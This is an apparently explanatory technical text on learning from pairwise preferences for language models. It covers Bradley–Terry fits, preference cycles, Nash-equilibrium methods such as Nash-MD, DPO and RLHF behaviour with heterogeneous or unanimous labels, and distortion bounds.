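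Munos, Valko and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). If a developer samples both responses in each pair independently from one policy, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives every response the correct average win rate against that policy, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. A model that produces a and b 40% of the time each and c 20% would generate the dataset in the table. Munos and colleagues also show that whenever the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, sampling from some other policy with the same possible responses leads to different scores.

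More data does not solve the problem. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores fit them exactly but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. With 131,072 training comparisons, the network came about equally close to those scores in both cases. Its predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones.

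### How often cycles occur

Tversky tested the rule with gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, in steps of 1/24 and 25 cents. Participants saw the payoffs as numbers but the chances only as shaded parts of a disc, so the chances of neighboring gambles looked nearly the same. Several participants tended to choose the higher payoff when they compared neighbors and the better chance when they compared the extremes, which produces a cycle. But Tversky had picked the eight participants from a group of 18 because they already leaned this way in a preliminary session.

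Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They argued that a cycle in someone's choice frequencies doesn't show that the person ever held a cyclic preference. Suppose a person ranks the options a, b, c on one day, b, c, a on the next and c, a, b on the third. Each day's ranking is consistent, but over the three days the person picks a over b two-thirds of the time, and does the same for b over c and c over a. Regenwetter and colleagues found that such mixtures of rankings could explain the data from many of the studies.

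However, a mixture of rankings can't explain every cycle. Any ranking satisfies at most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so in a mixture the three frequencies can't add up to more than 2. For the labeler who counts errors, they add up to 2.7, so changing moods could not explain that cycle. A single scoring function can't express either kind of cycle, but asking the person about their mood would help only if changing moods caused the cycle.

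Judgments of text are noisy enough to produce many cycles by accident. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A judge with a fixed ranking who reports each comparison correctly 80% of the time would show the same 68% agreement. If this judge compared each pair among three responses once, the answers would form a cycle 16% of the time.

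Most recent measurements concern language models as judges, which developers often use to label preference pairs. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had models compare three answers to each of a set of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent for 4% of instructions when the models that wrote the answers differed clearly in quality, and for 8.5% when all three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent for 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, a dataset of preferences between long answers, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) report cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

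Cycles are rarer between whole models than between single answers. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions and both orders of presentation, they found no cycle among 20 models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines part of the human votes collected by Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. In that data, GPT-4 beats every other model. Three weaker models violate strong stochastic transitivity in the observed votes, which is a milder failure than a cycle.

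In the most thorough test, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which any model with fixed scores and independent, equally distributed noise must satisfy. For *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, they asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, varying the wording and presenting each pair in both orders. In nearly every case the violations were too large for any such scoring model to explain, and they persisted when the wording and order were held fixed. In a task about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly picked the old woman over the athlete.

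A mixture of several rankings often predicted the held-out choices better than a single score did. Chawla and colleagues caution that their method can't distinguish a mixture from noise that is correlated between items, as in the essay with one corrected misspelling.

Two of the tasks had correct answers. Cities have a definite order by population, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices fitted a mixture of rankings in which Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, ranked third in some components and 41st in the dominant one. When preferences about a factual question like this form a cycle, a training method that reproduces the cycle also reproduces an error.

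The evidence against a single score is therefore strong for language models and weak for individual people. To show that one person has cyclic preferences about text, researchers would need that person's repeated judgments of the same three responses. None of these studies collected them. Cycles can also arise when developers pool judgments from people who disagree, even if each person is consistent.

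### Scoring pairs instead of responses

For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, a general preference model outputs P(y preferred to y′ | x). This probability and P(y′ preferred to y | x) must add up to 1. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model prompted with the question "which do you prefer?" and fine-tuning it on human comparisons with an ordinary classification loss.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the model's output for each pair is the share of people who choose y. Comparing a with b twice as often doesn't change this share, so the model would recover all three 90% preferences from either dataset above. Like a score, it can't be trusted on pairs that nobody compared.

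A table of pairwise preferences doesn't yet tell a developer which policy to train. With scores, the developer can look for the policy with the highest average score, but in a cycle every response loses to another one. Munos and colleagues therefore compare whole policies. The win rate of π against π′, written P(π preferred to π′), is the probability that people choose a response drawn from π over one drawn from π′. The goal is the policy whose worst win rate against any opponent is as high as possible:

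π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π preferred to π′).

In this game, each player chooses a policy and the two win rates add up to 1. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a solution. If both players use π*, neither can do better by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Since the game is symmetric, π* wins at least half the time against every other policy. When some response beats all the others, always giving that response is an equilibrium. In the cycle of 90% preferences, the equilibrium gives a, b and c a probability of one third each.

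DPO also returned equal probabilities when the developer collected the same number of comparisons for each pair, but only because the reference policy was uniform. If the reference policy instead gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the fitted scores are still equal, so DPO again returns the reference policy. A policy that always answers c would beat that reference policy 78% of the time.

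### Adding the reference policy

Munos and colleagues add the KL penalty from RLHF to the game. Each player loses β times the divergence of its policy from π_ref, and the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium. Against a fixed opponent, a player faces the second-stage objective of RLHF, with the win rate against that opponent as the reward. The best reply therefore has the form derived for the optimal policy, and at the equilibrium each policy is the best reply to itself:

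π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( P(y preferred to π* | x) / β ) / Z(x).

Each response still gets one number here, its win rate against π*, but that number changes with the policy, whereas a scoring function's scores are fixed. Win rates also lie between 0 and 1, so the same β gives a stronger penalty than it would with log-odds scores, which have no upper limit.

When β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the equilibrium is roughly 0.42 for a, 0.16 for b and 0.43 for c. The penalty keeps b less common than a, and a rival that always answers with c now wins about 60% of the time instead of 78%.

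Munos and colleagues also argue that when preferences shift slightly, the equilibrium changes smoothly, while the reward-maximizing policy jumps from one response to another. Their example omits the KL penalty from reward maximization. With the penalty, the optimal policy also changes smoothly, although the change becomes abrupt when β is small.

### Higher reward, lower win rate

The two objectives can have different optimal policies even when the preferences contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues construct an example in which the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with scores of 0 for a weak response, ln 2 for a decent one and ln 9 for an excellent one. If the policy is unconstrained, always giving the excellent response maximizes both objectives. But suppose the policy must produce the weak response twice as often as the excellent one, perhaps because both come from the same risky style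 of writing.

The risky style then has an average score of ln 9 / 3 ≈ 0.73, higher than the decent response's ln 2 ≈ 0.69. But people choose the decent response over the weak one 2/3 of the time and over the excellent one 2/11 of the time, so overall they choose it over the risky style 50 times out of 99. Maximizing the average score therefore selects the risky style, while maximizing the win rate selects the decent response.

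That margin is tiny, but it can be larger. With scores of ln 9 for the decent response and ln 1000 for the excellent one, the risky style still has the higher average score, and people choose the decent response 60% of the time. The conflict arises because a response that scores far above its rival can raise the average score a lot but adds at most 1 to the count of wins.

The example requires a restriction on the policy, but DPO and RLHF both impose a soft one through the KL penalty. The example doesn't show that win rate is the better objective, because a developer who cares about occasional brilliance might want the risky style. However, a large gap in score need not mean a large gap in quality.

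### Nash-MD

To find the equilibrium, a developer could repeatedly train the policy to beat its latest version. When preferences form a cycle, this training can fail to settle, because a policy that mostly gives a loses to one that mostly gives c, which loses to one that mostly gives b, which loses to one that mostly gives a. Several classical algorithms handle this by averaging all past policies, but the developer would then have to store and run many copies of a large language model.

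Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, needs only the current policy and the reference policy. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of optimization methods that the algorithm builds on. With a step size η, each round has two steps:

1. Form an opponent between the two policies, with probabilities proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Multiply each response's probability under that opponent by exp(η · its win rate against the opponent), and rescale to get π_(t+1).

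In the example with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the policy starts at the reference, so its first opponent is also the reference, against which a wins 50% of the time, b wins 22% and c wins 78%. With η = 1 and β = 0.1, the first round changes the probabilities to 0.794, 0.075 and 0.131. As c becomes more common, b's win rate rises, and the pull toward the reference policy keeps the probabilities from cycling forever.

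Munos and colleagues prove that if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). The bound applies to the final policy, so no averaging across rounds is needed.

The version for language models samples one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, then uses the preference model to judge which is better. A policy-gradient step then raises or lowers the probability of the current policy's response. Sampling from the exact opponent is impractical because computing its probabilities requires summing over all possible responses. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' predictions at each token, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

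They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version trained against a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, with a weight of 0.125 on the reference. It beat the RLHF model 59.8% of the time and a version trained purely against itself 59.2% of the time. A version trained only to beat the reference policy did so 94% of the time, but it won just 15% of comparisons with the RLHF model.

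Munos and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't establish that their approach is better than RLHF, because the two used different learned models and they didn't tune the settings thoroughly. The best version of their approach also beat all 13 other models in the comparison. The results therefore don't show that preference cycles made the RLHF model perform worse.

### Direct Nash Optimization and its successors

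*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) aims to combine general preferences with a training loss as simple as DPO's. Its algorithm works in large batches. In each round, the developer samples several responses per prompt from the current policy and estimates how often each would beat the policy's other responses. The developer then fits the next policy so that differences in its implicit reward match differences in these win rates. Rosset and colleagues prove that the average of the policies approaches the equilibrium.

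The practical version makes further approximations. GPT-4 supplies the preferences, its own answers are included among the candidates, and training uses only pairs with a large gap in quality. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way improved its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction following.

Several things changed at once in that comparison, including fresh samples and answers from a stronger model, so the gain doesn't measure the value of general preferences. The benchmark also compares every model with the same opponent, and Xu and colleagues found that such rankings can change with a different opponent.

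Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply the idea to image generators. The exact update requires each image's win rate against the previous policy, which takes a lot of computation to estimate. They replace this update with a logistic loss on pairs of preferred and rejected images, much like DPO's, and report better results than earlier preference-based methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

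A result about sampling that Munos and colleagues proved helps explain why this substitute can work. On pairs drawn from the current policy, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives each response the right average win rate, so it ranks responses by how often they beat that policy, even when the preferences are cyclic. A developer who repeats DPO with new samples and new labels in each round therefore already follows win rates to some extent. The scores mislead when the developer fits them once and keeps using them after the policy has changed.

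### Cost and convergence

Unlike DPO, Nash-MD needs sampling and an extra network during training. A preference model is also slower than a reward model at choosing among many responses. For 64 responses, a reward model computes 64 scores, whereas a preference model that compares every pair needs 2,016 evaluations.

The convergence proofs guarantee little for real language models. At β = 0.1, the Nash-MD bound falls to 0.1 only after about 8,000 rounds, and each round assumes an exact update of every possible response. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, prove a faster rate. Their method takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, and uses those win rates to update the original policy. The error shrinks by a constant factor per update, but the proof requires a step size below 1/(2n), where n is the number of possible responses.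 With 10^470 possible responses, the guaranteed progress per update is practically zero.

EGPO still did well in practice. Zhou and colleagues used it to train a model with 2 billion parameters, using preferences from a fine-tuned classifier, and the model beat the reference policy 77% of the time. Nash-MD reached 73% with a squared-error loss based on IPO, a variant of DPO, but only 55% in its policy-gradient version. The implementation mattered more than the choice between the two algorithms. Every method in the comparison was designed for general preferences or adapted to them, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them beats ordinary DPO.

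Zhou and colleagues also report non-transitive preferences. A rival method called MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but won 51% to 54% of its direct comparisons with Nash-MD. Both methods beat the reference policy, however, so this is a small violation of strong stochastic transitivity rather than a cycle.

### Whether a random answer helps the user

In the cycle of 90% preferences, the equilibrium policy picks one of the three responses at random, with equal probability. Whichever one the user gets, there is another that the user would prefer nine times out of ten. Always giving the same response would also win half the time against this policy, so randomizing does not improve the odds against it. The advantage of randomizing is that no opposing policy can beat it more than half the time. That matters to a company whose model competes with others on a leaderboard,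 but it doesn't help a person asking a question, who has no opponent.

There is also an old argument that people should want to correct cyclic preferences. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) cites it as the "money pump". Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a would pay a little to exchange b for a, then a for c, then c for b, and end up with b again and less money. Chatbot users rarely trade answers like this, so the practical harm is small, but the argument casts doubt on whether a policy should preserve the cycle.

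A better response depends on what causes the cycle. If a labeling model gets city populations wrong, the developer should correct the labels. If a labeler ignores single errors, the developer can ask how many extra words the labeler would accept to remove one error, and score answers at that rate. If someone's ranking changes with the purpose of the question, the developer can include the purpose in the prompt and keep using a single scoring function.

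## One score for many people

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. The rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b produce a cycle when three people hold one each, just as they do when one person switches between them. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described majority cycles in the 1780s.

The cycle remains even if the three people choose noisily. Suppose each person has their own scoring function and follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with scores of 2, 0 and −2 for their first, second and third choices. In the pooled data, a then beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 59% of the time, which no single scoring function can reproduce.

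### How averaging breaks the formula

Pooling can also make the formula inaccurate when nobody disagrees about the order. Suppose half the judges give a, b and c scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half are indifferent. The first half choose a over b 88% of the time and the second half 50%, so the pooled figure is 69%, and it is the same for b over c. The Bradley–Terry model predicts from these figures that a beats c 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. The judges with a preference choose a over c 98% of the time, only ten points more often than they choose a over b, because no frequency can exceed 100%.

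In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) identify the step of DPO's derivation that fails. They take the average of everyone's scores as the goal for a mixed population. The optimal policy for that goal has an implicit reward equal to the average score, up to a constant. But the labels reflect the average of people's choice probabilities, which differs from the probability that the logistic function gives for the average score difference. In the example, the average score of *a* is 2 higher than that of *c*. A single judge with that difference would choose *a* over *c* 88% of the time, but the pool does so 74% of the time.

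If the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.63, 0 and −0.63, but the average scores are 1, 0 and −1. At β = 1, DPO therefore multiplies the reference policy's ratio of the probability of a to that of c by 3.5, while the optimal policy for the average score would multiply it by 7.4. An explicit reward model fitted to the same labels has the same error.

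### The Borda count

When the data contain the same number of comparisons for every pair of responses, the fitted scores rank the responses by average win rate. This follows from Munos and colleagues' result about pairs sampled from one policy.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) connected this result to a voting rule called the Borda count. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it, so its total is proportional to its average win rate. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO, where the implicit rewards follow the Borda order. The policy's probabilities need not follow it, because they also depend on the reference policy. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) state that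 the probabilities do follow the Borda order when every labeler ranks all the responses and the reference policy is uniform.

According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the Borda count favors responses that many people find acceptable over responses that some people love. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. The first type gives long summaries a score of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Short and long summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium ones win 50.3% of their comparisons with either. DPO therefore gives medium summaries the highest implicit reward. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", although a company that must choose one length for everybody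 might consider it a sensible compromise.

A response's win rate also depends on the mix of responses it is compared with. In another of their examples, two types of user disagree about the responses y₁ and y₂, and raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of y₁ and y₂. But these two are almost tied in both datasets, so the trained policy would barely change.

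### Mild majorities and strong minorities

The difference between win rate and average benefit matters most when some people care much more than others. Suppose A is worth 0.1 more than B to 51% of labelers, B is worth 1 more than A to the other 49%, and everyone labels without error. B provides far more benefit on average, but A wins 51% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. Although the score gap is only 0.04, at β = 0.1 it makes A about 1.5 times as probable relative to B as it was before training.

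Labeling errors can correct this. If people follow the Bradley–Terry formula with those values as scores, the majority chooses A only 52% of the time and the minority chooses B 73% of the time. A then wins just 40% of comparisons, and B gets the higher score. But the effect of strong preferences is limited, because nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time. If 80% of people value A at 1 more than B and 20% value B at 10 more than A, A still wins 58% of comparisons, although B benefits people more on average.

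Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps them slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

A better algorithm can't fully solve this with the same data, since Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons can't always reveal which response has the higher average utility. The fitted scores rank responses correctly if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under mild conditions on that distribution. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the same-distribution requirement, because people disagree about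 it much more than about most advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn against always giving intense preferences more weight, because catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity or the labeling instructions. They studied the instructions using HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. Labelers picked the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half.

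They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with labelers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
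| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution of scores, using a low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method. The reward model outputs a probability distribution over scores for each response. Training maximizes the probability that a score drawn for the preferred response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. A response that is helpful but harmful is preferred under one set of instructions and rejected under the other, so the model learns a wide distribution for it. Ranking responses by the lowest 1% of their distributions penalizes wide distributions.

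The improvement came from using the distribution's low quantile, since its mean favored harmful answers more often than the ordinary model's score did. The experiment tested only the reward models, without training a chatbot on them. The method can, however, reveal context that nobody recorded. In a second version, which learns a mean and a variance for each response, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

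### How much benefit pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculate how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. They give each user a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that the user chooses x over y with probability σ(γ(u(x) − u(y))). The larger γ is (the paper calls it β), the more reliably users choose the response they value more. At γ = ln 99 ≈ 4.6, a user chooses a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99% of comparisons. To define a method's distortion, they divide the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach by the average utility of the policy the method returns. The distortion is the value of this ratio for the population where it is largest.

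If each user provides only one comparison, some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose γ ≈ 4.6 and 19% of users give response a a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 81% give a a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. With these proportions, every pair splits evenly in the pooled data, so no method can distinguish a from the rest. But the average utility of a is 0.19, and that of any other response is 0.08. In the worst case of this kind, the distortion is

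D = (γ/2) · (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ)),

which equals 2.34 at γ ≈ 4.6 and approaches γ/2 when γ is large. The bounds below assume unlimited data.

| Setting | Nash learning | RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy may be any distribution | D | At most D², and at least about γ when γ is large |
| Policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference | D | Can grow exponentially with γ |
| Same limit, with the two responses in a pair not sampled independently | D | No upper bound |

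Nash learning reaches the lowest possible distortion because its equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. A policy that wins half its comparisons against that one can't have a much lower average utility.

RLHF and DPO can do much worse under a KL limit because their scores depend on which pairs people compared. Suppose that for about 9% of users, response *b* has a utility of 1 and responses *a* and *c* have 0. For the other 91%, *c* has a utility of 1, *a* has 0.22 and *b* has 0. At γ ≈ 4.6, people choose *a* over *b* 66% of the time, and *a* has about twice the average utility of *b*. But *b* beats *c* 10% of the time, while *a* beats *c* only 7% of the time. If 90% of the responses in the data are *c*, comparisons with *c* dominate the fit, and *b* gets a higher score than *a*. This does no harm if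 the policy can answer with *c*, the best response. But if the reference policy almost never produces *c*, the KL limit leaves mainly *a* and *b*, and DPO favors *b*, the worse of the two.

This result requires training data that differ greatly from the reference policy's own responses. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both responses from the reference policy, a case in which Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be. The bounds Gölz and colleagues give are for the worst possible population, so they don't predict how much a typical one would lose.

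### Whether a richer model helps

A reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the response, and a larger model can represent finer distinctions. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide the model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the representation doesn't distinguish two responses, and the agreement cost arises when no score fits the remaining preferences. They prove that the same division applies to DPO. A richer representation reduces the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost by exposing more cycles in the preferences, so they argue that an intermediate size may be best.

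Dong and colleagues' own example casts doubt on this advice. Three responses form a cycle in which each preference holds two-thirds of the time. The best-fitting scores are all equal whether the representation merges two of the responses or separates all three, so the total loss is the same. That loss counts entirely as embedding loss when two responses are merged, and entirely as agreement cost when all three are separated. More generally, a reward model can ignore extra detail, so adding detail can't raise the lowest loss it could reach. In experiments that included ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, they often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate size, but this was probably due to imperfect fitting.

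Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a larger network can remove the error from limited capacity, but not the error from log-odds that don't add up. For pooled preferences, the developer has to change the data or the method to reduce the second error.

### Remedies with and without a reward model

Some remedies work equally well for both approaches, while others are easier with an explicit reward model.

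| Remedy | Explicit reward model | DPO | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the circumstances into the prompt | Same loss | Same loss | The circumstances, in training and in use |
| Separate scores for groups | One reward model per group | One policy per group | Group labels, or enough data per person to infer them |
| One policy for the average score | Average the groups' reward models | Approximate or wasteful with a single loss | Labels that identify annotators or their groups |
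| A distribution of scores | Distributional preference learning | No direct equivalent | No extra labels |

The simplest remedy is to put the circumstances into the prompt, but this works only if the developer knows which circumstances matter. The same information must also be in the prompt when someone uses the trained policy.

If nobody recorded the groups, the developer can try to infer them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a version of DPO by Chidambaram and colleagues that does so with expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating each annotator's type and training a policy for each type. One comparison per person isn't enough. If half the population ranks the responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues argue that pairwise labels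 can be insufficient in general and propose richer feedback, such as comparisons among three responses.

Representing a distribution of scores for each response requires an explicit reward model because a DPO policy has only one log-ratio per response. A developer could relabel the pairs with a distributional reward model and then run DPO, but would still have to train the reward model.

Training one policy for the average score is harder with DPO than with reward models. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can correct part of its error if each comparison comes with a second one by the same person. For the case where a person of every type labels every pair, they construct a loss that finds the optimal policy exactly. This loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no exact loss of this kind can use the other pairs.

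The example with the indifferent judges shows why agreement is enough. Suppose one judge from each half compares a with b. Both choose a with probability 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44, and both choose b with probability 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06. When they agree, the odds that they chose a are therefore about e² to 1, so the log-odds are 2, the sum of the two judges' score differences. Dividing by two gives the correct average of 1. But the judges disagree on half the pairs, and the loss discards those. With more types, unanimous pairs become rarer. A developer who trains a reward model for each type can use every label and then average the scores, but must train and store several models.

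DPO can also do this in stages. Holliday and colleagues show that when a developer runs DPO on one dataset and then uses the result as the reference policy for another, the order of the datasets doesn't matter. Each stage multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) for that dataset's scores and rescales them, so the scores from the stages are added together. With two groups of equal size, running DPO on each in turn with twice the usual β therefore produces the optimal policy for their average score. The method requires only group labels, but the result holds for ideal policies. A real network may lose part of what it learned in the first stage during the second.

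Developers can also combine groups with Nash learning. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses responses according to the user's groups and keeps the distortion bound D for every group, even when groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the algorithm's distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. These figures suggest that losses on real preferences can be much smaller than the worst case, although choosing among four coffees is far easier than writing text.

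### The case for one pooled score

Separate policies aren't always possible or desirable. A company may know nothing about the person asking, and Shirali and colleagues point out that a shared standard of truth or safety can matter more than individual taste. A single policy, whether or not it comes from a pooled score, then has to settle disagreements between people. *Differential Voting* (2026) argues that the choice of training loss is a normative decision, because different losses correspond to different voting rules.

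The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the collective order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count and DPO both violate this condition.

Averaging people's scores avoids this problem but gives more weight to labelers who choose more consistently, whether or not the outcome matters more to them. The scale of each labeler's scores is inferred from their choices, and more consistent choices produce larger score differences.

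Another method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the score of the worst-off group. But labels don't determine the level of anyone's scores. Suppose one group gives A and B scores of 2 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores makes A the better choice for the worst-off group, and subtracting 5 makes it B, but neither change affects the predicted labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's scores avoid this ambiguity.

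Nash learning has the best distortion bound, but Holliday and colleagues show that when the penalty for leaving the reference policy is too weak, it can lower a response's probability after some labelers move that response up in their rankings. DPO never does this, whatever the value of β. But DPO can make a response less probable when a new labeler who ranks it first joins the pool. Nash learning's results also depend on the order of the training stages.

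A developer who pools labels still chooses who provides them and which responses those people compare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't reflect society's preferences. Recruiting labelers in proportion to the intended users would correct that imbalance with either DPO or an explicit reward model. But if most users are wealthy, the Pell Grant advice would still lose, because wealthy users with a mild preference would outvote the students who need the money.

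## Unanimous labels and unbounded scores

Disagreement between labelers keeps the fitted scores finite. If every label on a pair favors C over A, the observed frequency is 100%, which the logistic curve approaches but never reaches. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it.

Pairs with unanimous labels are common because many datasets contain only one label per pair. If people choose C over A 80% of the time, the observed frequency from a single label is still either 0% or 100%. With three labels, all three would agree 52% of the time.

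### How β loses its effect

Suppose a share p of the labels favor C over A. DPO's best fit multiplies the reference policy's ratio of C to A by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). At β = 1, that factor is 4 when p is 80%, 99 when p is 99% and 999 when p is 99.9%. Raising β to 10 reduces the factor for p = 99% to about 1.6, but when p is 100%, the factor is infinite for every β.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) illustrated this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* with 1,000 equally good responses, a uniform reference policy and 1,000 random comparisons. The ideal policy is uniform, but by chance some responses won all their comparisons and many lost all of theirs. DPO concentrated the probability on a few winners and pushed the probability of losers as low as e^(−57). Raising β had little effect.

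The scores diverge whenever the responses to a prompt can be split into two groups and one group won every comparison between them. This is always the case for a prompt with one pair and one label. With three responses and one label per pair, the scores diverge if the labels form a consistent ranking and are equal if the labels form a cycle.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Under these assumptions, DPO's loss approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of the losing responses go to zero and the winning responses keep some probability, however small. β affects how fast training approaches this result but doesn't change the result.

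In the three-response example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the only label favors C over A, and β = 1. One policy gives C a probability of 0.99 and A 0.005, and its loss is 0.002. Another gives B 0.98, C 0.02 and A one in a billion, and its loss is 0.00000002. The second policy fits the label better, although it cuts C's probability from 0.2 to 0.02.

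### How an explicit reward model can help

An explicit reward model is trained with the same loss, so its ideal scores are infinite too. Azar and colleagues argue that the model never reaches those scores in practice because developers regularize it. This leaves the reward model underfitted, which they consider crucial to RLHF's robustness.

Suppose the difference between the reward model's scores for C and A stops growing at 3, which corresponds to a 95% preference for C. The second stage of RLHF then has a finite optimum, because the KL penalty can limit the effect of a finite reward. At that optimum, the probability of C relative to A is higher by a factor of 20 at β = 1 and 1.35 at β = 10.

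This advantage depends on how developers train the reward model. If they trained a flexible one long enough without regularization, its scores would diverge too. They can also stop DPO early, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge. If they stop when the implicit rewards of C and A differ by 3, the ratio of C to A has changed by the same factor as in RLHF.

Early stopping doesn't control the rest of the distribution. In RLHF, the optimal probability of B depends on B's own score. A dataset that compares only C with A contains no information about B, so DPO changes B's probability only as a side effect of its updates on C and A. Azar and colleagues tested DPO only on small synthetic problems and didn't include an explicit reward model, so their explanation of RLHF's robustness is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

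### Maximizing a win rate

Azar and colleagues propose a family of objectives called ΨPO. The policy π produces a response y, and a fixed distribution μ, which also supplied the responses in the dataset, produces an opponent y′. The goal is to maximize

E[ Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) ] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where Ψ can be any function that never decreases. The weight τ has the role that β has in DPO.

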